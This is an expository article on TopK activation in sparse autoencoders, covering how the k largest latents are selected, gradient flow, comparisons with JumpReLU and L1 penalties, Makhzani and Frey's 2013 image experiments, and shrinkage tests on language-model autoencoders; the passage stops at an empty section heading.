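# Top-k activation in sparse autoencoders: its effect on learned features and the choice of k

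## How a sparse autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations

A k-sparse autoencoder is a neural network that receives a list of numbers, keeps the k hidden units that respond most strongly, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the list from those k units alone. A researcher fixes k before training. The rule for choosing the units, called TopK, dates from 2013, when Makhzani and Frey first circulated *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014), a conference paper that applied it to images. TopK is now used mainly in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) trained k-sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of two language models, GPT-2 small and GPT-4, hoping to break those activations into parts that a person can recognise and name. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million hidden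 units.

### Why the hidden layer is wide and mostly inactive

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into the values of a hidden layer, and a decoder, which turns those values back into a copy of the input. Training adjusts the weights of both until the copy is close to the original, and it requires no labels. The copy itself isn't needed, but the hidden layer is useful because the decoder reconstructs the input from it alone.

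An autoencoder can compress data if its hidden layer is narrower than its input, and Hinton and Salakhutdinov used autoencoders this way in 2006. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a hidden layer wider than its input, often many times wider, but only a few of its hidden units, or latents, may be active on any one input.

The case for the extra width rests on superposition, the storage of more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the data, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, including one that had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five,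 in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles interfere, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others, but this rarely matters for features that rarely occur together. Layers with many dimensions also have room for many features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, but work on SAEs largely assumes that they do.

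If a layer with d dimensions holds more than d features, an autoencoder needs more than d latents to give each feature its own direction, which is why its hidden layer is wide. But any d linearly independent directions can reconstruct any d-dimensional vector exactly, so a wide autoencoder that can use all its latents at once can reach zero error with meaningless directions. Limiting the number of active latents rules out this solution. It also fits the assumption behind superposition that a given piece of text involves only a small share of the features a model can represent.

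### From input to reconstruction

In the language-model case, the input x is the vector of activations that the model holds at one layer for one token, a word or piece of a word. The autoencoder of Gao and colleagues processes it as follows:

$$u = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

$$z = \text{TopK}(u)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

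The input x is a vector with d entries. The autoencoder subtracts the bias b_pre, also of length d, from x before encoding and adds it back after decoding. The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows, one per latent, and the dot product of each row with the shifted input is that latent's pre-activation, one entry of u. TopK turns the n pre-activations into n activations z, of which at most k are nonzero. Each of the n columns of the decoder matrix W_dec is a direction in the input space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of at most k dictionary directions plus the bias, and the basic loss is only the squared distance between x̂ and x.

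For GPT-2 small, d is 768. One of the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained on the model had 32,768 latents, about 43 per dimension. At k = 32, one latent in 1,024 is active on a given token.

The rule itself is short. Let T_k(u) be the set of positions of the k largest entries of u. Then

$$\text{TopK}(u)_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } i \in T_k(u) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

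If two pre-activations tie for the last of the k places, a common convention keeps the one with the lower index. If fewer than k are positive, the top-k rule alone would keep a negative value, so Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They found that this made no visible difference to training, because with a sensible k the largest values are almost always positive. The ranking takes sign into account, so a pre-activation of −5 ranks below one of 0.1. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) objects that this splits a concept with two poles, such as male and female, across two latents or loses one pole altogether, and proposes ranking by absolute value instead.

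### An example with six latents

Suppose an autoencoder has six latents and k = 2, and some input produces the pre-activations below.

| Latent | Pre-activation | Activation after TopK | Gradient from this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | no |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | yes |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0 | no |

Latents 1 and 4 keep their values. The reconstruction is 2.1 times the first dictionary direction, plus 1.7 times the fourth, plus the bias. Latent 6 contributes nothing, although its pre-activation of 1.6 is close to latent 4's 1.7. A plain ReLU would have kept five of the six latents.

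A slight change to the input can abruptly change which latents are kept. If it raises latent 6's pre-activation from 1.6 to 1.71 and leaves the others alone, latent 4's activation drops from 1.7 to zero and latent 6's jumps from zero to 1.71. If the two latents' dictionary directions are nearly the same, the reconstruction hardly changes. If they are perpendicular and of length one, it moves by about 2.4, roughly twenty times the change in the pre-activation. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, studied these jumps in image classifiers that use the same rule. They found that a smaller k makes the jumps larger. They also proved that in layers with random weights, the wider the layer, the smaller the input change needed to alter which activations are kept. Dictionaries for language models combine a small k with a very wide layer, so near-ties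 like the one between latents 4 and 6 should be common in them.

### What the backward pass changes

Training works by computing the gradient of the loss, that is, how the loss would change with each weight, and moving the weights the other way. Write w_i for the encoder row of latent i, v_i for its dictionary direction, and m_i for a marker that equals 1 if TopK selected the latent and 0 if not. For one input the gradients are

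$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = 2\,z_i\,(\hat{x} - x)$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = 2\,m_i\,\big(v_i \cdot (\hat{x} - x)\big)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

Both expressions are zero for an unselected latent, the first because z_i is zero and the second because m_i is zero. In the example, latents 1 and 4 change and the other four do not. Makhzani and Frey describe the same step, writing that the error flows back only through the k largest activations.

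The selection step receives no gradient. The marker m_i has a slope of zero where a small change in the weights leaves the set of selected latents unchanged, and no defined slope where the change swaps one latent for another. Training therefore computes gradients with this set held fixed. Suppose that latent 6 is not selected but points exactly along the part of the input that the reconstruction has missed. Selecting it would lower the loss, but its marker multiplies that signal by zero, so nothing in the gradient favours latent 6 over latent 4. Getting a gradient through the selection requires replacing it with a smooth approximation. *SoftSAE* (2026) does this during training, using selection weights between 0 and 1, and then returns to the exact rule.

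Training succeeds despite the jumps that the top-k rule creates. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because the jumps lie close together as the input varies but far apart as the weights vary, so a small weight update seldom crosses one. Averaging over many inputs also helps. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, each latent is active on an average of 128 tokens per batch and learns from all of them.

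Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) point out in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that a latent no input selects receives zero gradient on its encoder weights and so cannot move towards a useful direction, whether its pre-activations are always negative or merely never among the k largest. Its pre-activations can still change indirectly, because all latents share the bias b_pre, which learns from every input, and each update to it shifts every pre-activation a little.

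### A threshold that moves with the input

TopK acts as a threshold that depends on the input. In the example, any cut-off between 1.6 and 1.7 gives the same result as keeping the two largest pre-activations. For a second input with pre-activations 0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.4, TopK keeps 0.8 and 0.5, so the cut-off drops to between 0.4 and 0.5.

The natural comparison is with JumpReLU, an activation rule with a fixed threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own positive threshold θ_i, which the autoencoder learns in training:

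$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(u_i) = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With every threshold at 1.0, JumpReLU keeps three latents on the first input (2.1, 1.7 and 1.6) and none on the second. Gao and colleagues describe their TopK autoencoder as a JumpReLU autoencoder whose threshold changes from example to example so that exactly k latents are active.

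JumpReLU's thresholds need training, but the loss gives them no ordinary gradient, for the same reason that it gives none to the TopK selection. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate a gradient from the pre-activations close to the threshold. The number of active latents in JumpReLU can also miss its target, whereas TopK fixes it at k by construction. In an experiment from *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), random noise on the pre-activations reduced the number of active latents in a JumpReLU autoencoder to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, against a target of 256.

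Under TopK, whether a latent is kept depends on the activations of the other latents. On the first input, latent 6 was set to zero at 1.6 because two others were larger, while on the second input a latent was kept at 0.5. So no single activation value marks a latent as present. TopK also keeps k latents for an input with little in it. Gao and colleagues list this fixed count as a limitation and call it "likely suboptimal". A later variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the count can differ between inputs.

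### The L1 alternative and the usual measurements

Before TopK came into use on language models, the standard way to keep most latents inactive was a penalty in the loss. The encoder used a plain ReLU, and training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations, and λ sets its weight. The L0 norm ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero activations. In the six-latent example, the code has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.8 after TopK, and an L0 of 5 and an L1 of 6.6 after a plain ReLU. With an L1 penalty, a researcher has to adjust λ until L0 reaches the desired value. The penalty also reduces the remaining nonzero activations, an effect called shrinkage.

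Papers usually report L0 as an average over tokens, but *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same symbol for the proportion of latents that are zero, so a high value there means a sparse code.

To judge the reconstruction, researchers divide the squared error by the error of a trivial guess, which is to return the mean activation x̄ every time:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

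A normalised error of zero means a perfect copy, and one means no improvement on the guess. Explained variance is one minus the normalised error, so an error of 0.2 corresponds to an explained variance of 80%. Some work, including *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), puts the variance of the error in the numerator instead of its mean square. The variance ignores any constant offset in the error, so the two versions agree only when the error averages to zero.

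Neither number measures whether the latents match real features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Plain TopK recovered 99.9% in the same setting. With more realistic, uneven frequencies, recovery ranged from 7% to 43% across the designs.

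A dead latent is one that has not fired over a long stretch of data. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, as do later papers such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026). This cutoff is a convention, and a latent for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead. *Mind the Tail* (2026) also counts latents as dead if they fire less often than a small threshold on a test set.

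### Older relatives of the rule

Networks that pick out their largest values are much older than TopK autoencoders. Xiao and colleagues trace them to Grossberg, who showed in 1982 how a network modelled on biological circuits could identify the largest of several numbers. In 1989, Majani and colleagues extended this to the K largest and named the result K-winners-take-all. Those networks output only yes or no for each unit, whereas TopK also passes on the value. One precedent for the moving threshold is *Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning* (2019), which implements a version of k-winners-take-all by subtracting from all units a number chosen so that only the top k stay positive.

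Top-k sparse autoencoders also derive from sparse coding, which looks for the best way to write an input as a combination of a few dictionary directions. Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 how to learn the dictionary from data. For every input, sparse coding must search for the code z with a limited number of nonzero entries that minimises the squared reconstruction error. Makhzani and Frey considered the standard search procedures too slow for large problems.

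Zhu and colleagues show that TopK is a single step of such a search. The step starts with all activations at zero and follows the gradient to reduce the squared error, which gives a matrix times the shifted input, the same form as the encoder. It then moves to the nearest vector that has at most k nonzero entries, none of them negative, by keeping the k largest values and setting the rest to zero. If the objective instead includes a fixed penalty λ for every nonzero entry, keeping a value u lowers the objective only when u²/2 exceeds λ, which gives JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). An SAE stops after this one step and relies on trained encoder weights to make up for the missing steps. Encoding then takes one matrix multiplication and a selection, and Xiao and colleagues note that the time to find the k largest values grows only linearly with the number of units.

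## The first k-sparse autoencoders, trained on images in 2013

By 2013 several groups had found that sparse representations help with image classification, but their networks combined sparsity with special activation functions, random sampling and penalty terms. Makhzani and Frey, at the University of Toronto, wanted to know how well sparsity works by itself. They built an autoencoder that was linear except that it kept only the k largest hidden activations. They trained it on small images, then measured how well a simple classifier could label the images from those activations alone.

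### One weight matrix for encoding and decoding

The 2013 autoencoder uses the same matrix W in both directions, an arrangement called tied weights:

$$u = W^\top x + b, \qquad z = \text{TopK}(u), \qquad \hat{x} = Wz + b'$$

Column w_i of W is both the pattern that latent i responds to and the pattern it adds to the reconstruction. It has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture, which image researchers call a filter. The vectors b and b' are biases. There is no ReLU, so the computation is linear once TopK has picked the k latents.

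Makhzani and Frey ran most of their experiments on two datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 input dimensions. They trained an autoencoder with 1,000 latents on it. NORB contains stereo pairs of photographs of toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. They shrank each pair to 2,048 numbers and trained an autoencoder with 4,000 latents. Both autoencoders have fewer than two latents per input dimension, which is narrow by later standards.

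### From iterative thresholding to an autoencoder

Makhzani and Frey anticipated Zhu and colleagues' account of TopK as one step of a sparse-coding search in their 2013 paper. They started with iterative thresholding with inversion, a procedure for finding a sparse code z when the dictionary W is already known, and simplified it into an autoencoder.

Each round of the procedure starts by estimating the support, the set of latents that should be nonzero:

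$$\Gamma = \text{supp}_k\big(z + W^\top(x - Wz)\big)$$

Here supp_k returns the positions of the k largest entries. The formula measures how well each dictionary direction matches the part of the input that the current code z leaves unexplained, adds z, and keeps the positions of the k largest results. In the first round z is zero, so the expression reduces to supp_k(Wᵀx), which is the TopK selection without the bias.

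The round then calculates the values on that support by least squares, the inversion of the name:

$$z_\Gamma = (W_\Gamma^\top W_\Gamma)^{-1} W_\Gamma^\top x$$

W_Γ contains only the selected columns, and the inverse corrects for overlap between them. Suppose x is the sum of two unit-length directions whose dot product is 0.5. The product Wᵀx gives 1.5 for each direction, because the other direction adds 0.5. Applying the inverse restores the correct value of 1.

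The matrix that multiplies x in the formula is the matrix P that minimises ‖x − W_Γ P x‖². Solving for P requires computing the inverse for every image, which is slow, so Makhzani and Frey take one gradient step towards P instead. If P is the encoder, this step is ordinary backpropagation into the encoder weights.

The last step is the dictionary update. Conventional sparse coding holds the whole code fixed during this step, whereas Makhzani and Frey hold only the support fixed and let the dictionary and the nonzero values change together, by backpropagating into the decoder weights. One training step of the autoencoder therefore replaces support estimation (the forward pass), inversion (the encoder gradient) and the dictionary update (the decoder gradient). With tied weights, both gradients update the same matrix.

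Stopping after one round is the weak point, because with a fixed dictionary the thresholding procedure generally needs several rounds to find the right support. Makhzani and Frey argued that a learned dictionary can adapt until the first round is enough, and they offered a theorem about when one round is enough.

### When one pass finds the right latents

The theorem uses the coherence μ of the dictionary, which is the largest absolute dot product between any two of its unit-length directions. The coherence is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular to each other and 1 if the same direction appears twice.

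Suppose that an input is exactly x = Wz, where z has k positive entries sorted from the largest, z₁, to the smallest, z_k. Then the k largest entries of Wᵀx are at the correct positions if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}$$

A latent outside the true support should score zero, but it picks up interference of at most μz₁ from each of the k active directions, or kμz₁ in total. A latent inside the support scores at least z_k minus interference from the other k − 1 directions, or z_k − (k − 1)μz₁. If the condition holds, every latent inside the support therefore scores higher than every latent outside it.

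Without such a condition, TopK can pick the wrong latents even on a clean input. For example, suppose the input is the sum of two perpendicular unit directions, and a third direction that isn't part of the input has a dot product of 0.6 with each of them. The third direction's pre-activation is 1.2, while the other two each have a pre-activation of 1. At k = 2, TopK keeps the third and drops one of the two that make up the input.

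On MNIST the condition is very demanding. At k = 25, with all coefficients equal, the coherence may be at most 1/50, or 0.02. Every one of the 499,500 pairs of filters would have to be within about 1.1 degrees of a right angle. There is also a floor on how low coherence can go when a dictionary has more directions than dimensions. This floor is the Welch bound, which *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (2015) gives for N directions in M dimensions as

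$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N - M}{M(N - 1)}}$$

For 1,000 directions in 784 dimensions the bound is about 0.017, so a dictionary that meets the condition at k = 25 would have to be close to the bound. Even a dictionary exactly at the bound would satisfy the theorem only for inputs whose smallest active coefficient is at least 83% of the largest. Among 1,000 random directions, the closest pair would typically have a dot product of about 0.17, about ten times the bound, which would limit k to 2.

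At k = 40 the theorem requires a coherence of at most 0.0125, which no dictionary of this size can achieve. The requirement also can't be met at any k that Makhzani and Frey report on NORB, where their values ran from 75 to 200. The dictionary there has 4,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions, so by the Welch bound its coherence is at least about 0.015, which rules out any k above 32.

TopK may still have picked the right latents, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It guards against the worst case, in which all the interference adds up. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) quotes an average-case result for supports drawn uniformly at random. One-pass thresholding then works with high probability if kμ² log N is below roughly (z_k/z₁)². Ignoring the unstated constant, k = 25 and N = 1,000 allow a coherence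 of about 0.076, nearly four times the worst-case figure. The analysis behind such results assumes that coefficients have random signs, so that interference partly cancels. TopK keeps mostly positive values, so in an autoencoder the cancelling would have to come from the dictionary directions instead.

More rounds of thresholding would help mainly with unequal coefficients. *Coherence Analysis of Iterative Thresholding Algorithms* (Maleki, 2009) proves that a version that keeps the k largest values each round, with no inversion step, finds the correct support whenever k is below 1/(3.1μ). Unequal coefficients only increase the number of rounds, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their ratios. If k is 10 and the smallest coefficient is a tenth of the largest, one pass needs a coherence of 0.005, which is not achievable on MNIST, whereas repeated passes need about 0.032. The repeated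 version assumes that the true k is known, and Maleki suggests estimating it by cross-validation when it isn't.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether training produces an incoherent dictionary, though there is some later evidence that it does. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared TopK, ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders with 1,000 latents on MNIST. They measured how much a direction can overlap in total with a group of others, which is less sensitive than coherence to a single pair with high overlap. TopK had the least overlap and ReLU the most.

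That tendency is a problem if the features in the data are correlated, as a digit and its strokes are. Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders miss such features, and they built an autoencoder that restores the missing rounds of selection. It selects one latent, subtracts its contribution from the input, and selects the next based on what is left of the input. At k = 10 it learned both pen strokes and clean whole digits, and its reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, while that of the one-pass designs levelled off.

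### What k did to the filters

Makhzani and Frey displayed the MNIST filters at several values of k. At k = 100, the filters were short pieces of stroke at particular places. At k = 40, the strokes were longer, and at k = 10, many filters looked like whole digits.

If 100 latents can contribute to an image, each needs to cover only a little of it, but if only 10 can, each must cover more, which favours filters close to a complete digit. Makhzani and Frey considered both extremes unsuitable for their purpose. A linear classifier can't do much with very local marks because it has no further layer to combine them, though Makhzani and Frey thought such filters might still serve to initialise a deeper network. Whole-digit filters don't break the image into parts that different digits share.

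Whether the filters look like strokes or whole digits seems to depend on more than k. Costa and colleagues also trained autoencoders with 1,000 latents on MNIST, and their TopK filters at k = 10 resembled pen strokes. Among their one-pass designs, only the ReLU autoencoder learned filters that looked like full digits. Their TopK design had separate encoder and decoder weights and an auxiliary loss, and they displayed only the 25 most frequently active filters, which may not be typical of the rest. Any of these could explain why their results differ from those of 2013.

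### Error rates on MNIST and NORB

Makhzani and Frey compared the k-sparse autoencoder with a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), an older kind of network that learns a probability distribution over its inputs, and with autoencoders regularised with noise. They trained each model without labels, froze it, and trained a logistic regression classifier on its hidden activations. The denoising autoencoder learned to reconstruct complete images from copies with 20% of the pixels removed. The dropout autoencoder had half of its hidden units switched off at random during training.

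| Input to the classifier | MNIST error | NORB error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20% | 23% |
| RBM | 1.81% | 10.6% |
| Dropout autoencoder | 1.80% | 10.1% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1.95% | 9.5% |
| Denoising and dropout together | 1.60% | 9.3% |
| k-sparse, largest k listed | 1.54% (k = 40) | 10.4% (k = 200) |
| k-sparse, middle k | 1.35% (k = 25) | 8.6% (k = 150) |
| k-sparse, smallest k listed | 2.10% (k = 10) | 9.5% (k = 75) |

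On both datasets, the middle value of k did best and outperformed every other method, but the choice of k mattered more than the choice of method. At k = 10 on MNIST, the k-sparse autoencoder was worse than every alternative except raw pixels, and at k = 200 on NORB, it outperformed only the RBM and raw pixels. The best k was 2.5% of the latents on MNIST and 3.75% on NORB, so the best percentage did not carry over from one dataset to the other.

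The differences between methods on MNIST are small. The gap between 1.35% and 1.60% is 25 test images out of 10,000, and chance alone would typically change a count of 135 errors by about 12. The gap between k = 40 and the best competing method is six images. Baseline results also depend on how carefully the baselines are tuned. In Makhzani and Frey's next paper, which used a different linear classifier, a plain RBM reached 1.60%. The rise from 1.35% to 2.10% at k = 10 is much too large to be due to chance, so the evidence that too small a k hurts classification is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the methods.

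These error rates also do not test the recovery theorem, because the true code of a handwritten digit is unknown. A low error shows that the selected latents were useful for telling digits apart, but not that they were the correct ones.

### Using more latents at test time

Makhzani and Frey kept the k largest activations during training, but when computing features for the classifier in that comparison, they kept the αk largest, with α at least 1 and chosen on validation data. The best MNIST result used k = 25 and α = 3, so 75 latents were active per image. The best NORB result used k = 150 and α = 2, so 300 were active.

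Makhzani and Frey took the idea of keeping more latents for classification than in training from earlier work on image classification, where the best encoding for a classifier often differed from the one used to learn the dictionary. In k-means clustering, for example, training assigns each image to its nearest cluster, but classifiers do better with graded memberships in several clusters. In a k-sparse autoencoder, training with a small k forces the filters to become long strokes. After training, the latents ranked just below the top k still carry information about the image that a classifier can use. Makhzani and Frey described the gain from including them as slight.

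The extra latents suit a classifier because it learns its own weights for them, whereas the decoder's weights are fixed after training. When Costa and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from the image model DINOv2 and varied k afterwards, the TopK reconstructions often got worse, especially when k was far larger than in training. They attribute this to the decoder specialising in sums of exactly k directions. Researchers have since made similar test-time changes to k in language-model autoencoders.

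### Lowering k during training

Makhzani and Frey observed that when k was small, the algorithm assigned individual latents to groups of images in the first few passes over the data, much as k-means does. TopK then kept selecting the same latents, and each selection strengthened them. The others received no gradient and did not change. The 2013 paper calls these hidden units "dead".

Makhzani and Frey's remedy was to start with a large k and reduce it during training. To reach k = 15 on MNIST, they lowered k linearly from 100 over the first half of training, then held it at 15 for the second half. An average latent is active on 6,000 of the 60,000 training images per pass at k = 100, and on 900 at k = 15. The early phase thus gives nearly every latent a chance to learn something before k becomes small. They reported that this schedule let them train all the filters even at low k.

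He, Shu and colleagues (2024) also used this schedule when training the 256 sparse autoencoders of *Llama Scope* on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They found that with a fixed k, some latents did not become active until halfway through training. They therefore started with as many active latents as the layer has dimensions (4,096) and lowered the number to its target over the first 10% of training steps. Dead latents were rarely a problem in their autoencoders, and they used no extra loss to revive them. Gao and colleagues instead used an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which left almost no dead latents by the end of training.

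### Winner-take-all autoencoders

Makhzani and Frey (2014) kept every latent in use a different way in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*. They ranked each latent's responses across a batch of images, whereas the k-sparse autoencoder ranks all the latents on one image. For each latent, they kept the strongest few per cent of responses in the batch and set the rest to zero. With a batch of 100 images and a rate of 5%, every latent stays active on the five images it responds to most strongly.

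They called this lifetime sparsity, because it limits how often a latent is active over the data, and contrasted it with the population sparsity of the k-sparse rule, which limits how many latents are active for each image. Under lifetime sparsity, the average number of active latents per image is fixed, but the number can vary between images. An image may have no active latents if it is not among the images that activate any latent most strongly. BatchTopK also selects across a batch, but it ranks the activations of all latents together, so some latents may not be active for any image in the batch.

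Because the rule keeps each latent's largest responses in every batch, every latent receives a gradient. Makhzani and Frey reported no dead filters and no need for a schedule, even at rates as low as 1%. The exception, in principle, is a latent whose pre-activation is negative on the whole batch. The encoder ends in a ReLU, so such a latent has no positive response to keep and would learn nothing. The rule also makes all latents active about equally often, which is reasonable for pen strokes but fits poorly with features that appear in one input out of many thousands.

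The rule requires a batch for comparison, and a single test image has none. Makhzani and Frey therefore turned the sparsity off at test time and used all the ReLU outputs, which departs further from training than the factor α did. The filters changed with the sparsity rate much as they had with k. High rates produced marks too local for classification, lower rates produced longer strokes, and very low rates produced filters too global to divide a digit into parts.

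On MNIST, an autoencoder with 2,000 latents and a 5% rate had an error of 1.20%, compared with 1.35% for the k-sparse autoencoder. Training another one on top of its output reduced the error to 1.11%. The comparison changes several things at once, because the new network had twice as many latents, its encoder typically had several layers, and the classifier was a support vector machine instead of logistic regression. Makhzani and Frey attributed the better results to being able to train larger networks once dead latents were no longer a problem.

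They also adapted the method to larger images, on which a plain autoencoder wastes latents by learning the same edge or nose separately at each position. In the convolutional version, each filter slides over the whole image and produces a map of responses, and only the largest response in each map is kept. The lifetime rule then keeps the top few per cent of these responses across the batch. Without constraints this strong, convolutional autoencoders learned filters that just copied pixels, even with added noise or dropout.

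A two-layer convolutional version had an error rate of 0.48% on MNIST when the classifier had all 60,000 labels, close to the 0.53% of a convolutional network trained directly on the labels. With only 300 labels, its error rate was 3.47%, compared with 7.18% for the convolutional network, because the autoencoder could still learn its filters from all the unlabelled images.

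## TopK compared with the L1 penalty on GPT-2

Gao and colleagues criticized the L1 penalty that TopK replaced mainly because it shrinks activations and because λ must be tuned to reach a given L0. Both problems can be derived in a short calculation.

### How an L1 penalty shrinks activations

Take an orthonormal dictionary, one whose directions all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The squared error then splits into a separate term for each latent. If x_i is the size of the input along direction i and z_i is the latent's activation, the best z_i is the one that minimises

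$$(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda |z_i|$$

For positive z_i, the slope of this expression is −2(x_i − z_i) + λ, which equals zero when z_i = x_i − λ/2. If x_i is positive but smaller than λ/2, this formula gives a negative number, so the minimum is at z_i = 0. The penalty therefore sets weak values to zero and subtracts λ/2 from the rest.

| Size in the input | L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 | TopK with k = 2 |
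|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Both codes use the same two latents, but the squared error is 0.1025 with the L1 penalty and 0.0225 with TopK. The penalty shrinks the weaker latent's activation by 40% and the stronger one's by 20%. Training with the penalty still favors these shrunken values because their total loss is 0.54, compared with 0.62 for the exact values.

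Statisticians have known this effect since the 1990s from the Lasso, a form of linear regression with the same penalty. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the constant subtraction for autoencoders and looked for it in Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the inputs. Retraining the decoder without the penalty, along with a scaling factor for each latent, removed between 45% and 80% of the shortfall in those five layers. Some shortfall is unavoidable because a sparse code always leaves something out. Frequently active latents needed larger corrections, which the calculation doesn't predict, so a constant subtraction is only a first approximation.

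A ReLU encoder has a related problem that doesn't come from the penalty. In their JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present, and low but sometimes still positive when it is absent. The ReLU keeps those small false positives. Lowering the encoder bias would remove them, but it would also reduce the true activations by the same amount. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this trade-off because they don't change the value of a selected latent. Zhu and colleagues derive TopK and JumpReLU from restrictions on the number of active latents, and the ReLU from an L1 penalty. They attribute the better reconstruction of TopK and JumpReLU to this difference.

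Rescaling the autoencoder can also lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. Halving the encoder's outputs and doubling the lengths of the decoder directions halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one, or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. TopK has no L1 penalty, so it doesn't have this problem, although Gao and colleagues found that fixing the lengths still improved reconstruction slightly.

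### A count that depends on the data

With λ = 0.4 and an orthonormal dictionary, every latent whose input size exceeds 0.2 stays active. An input with sizes 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 activates all four latents, and an input with nothing above 0.2 activates none. Unlike with TopK, the number of active latents can vary between inputs, which may suit text because some tokens plausibly involve more features than others.

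The practical drawback of the L1 penalty is that no formula gives the λ needed for a desired average number of active latents. *Mind the Tail* includes ReLU autoencoders that averaged 6.75 active latents at a λ of 0.1 and 150.69 at 0.01, a 22-fold change for a tenfold change in λ. Gao and colleagues trained their ReLU autoencoders at five values of λ and had to interpolate between the results to compare designs at an L0 of 128.

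*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, automates this search with a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches a target. JumpReLU autoencoders also need tuning to reach a chosen L0, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes as resource-intensive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained a JumpReLU version whose loss penalises the squared relative distance between L0 and a chosen target, which makes the average number of active features nearly as easy to set as k.

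### Re-optimising the values of frozen latents

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage directly. They ran a trained encoder, recorded which latents were active on each input, and held that selection and the decoder fixed. They then searched for the non-negative activations of those latents that gave the lowest squared error. If the encoder's activations were too small, the search would raise them. In the example above, it would raise 0.8 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.5 and leave the TopK values unchanged.

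Refinement increased the activations of the ReLU autoencoders on average, while those of the TopK autoencoders changed less and showed no overall tendency to rise or fall. Reconstruction improved noticeably in both. One would expect improvement without growth if dictionary directions overlap, making some activations too high and others too low. The refinement is essentially the inversion step that Makhzani and Frey left out of their autoencoder.

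Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small artificial model that compresses features into eight dimensions. Both autoencoders had 128 latents, with about four active on an average input.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Mean change in active values | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

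Bal's changes go in the same direction as Gao and colleagues', and Bal also measures the growth. The two results differ in how much refinement improves reconstruction. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, refined ReLU autoencoders still reconstructed worse than TopK ones. Bal reports average errors before refinement of 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. If the percentages in the table hold for those averages, refinement lowers the errors to about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. Shrinkage would then account for the whole reconstruction gap in the toy model, but only for part of it in a language model.

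### What else may separate the two

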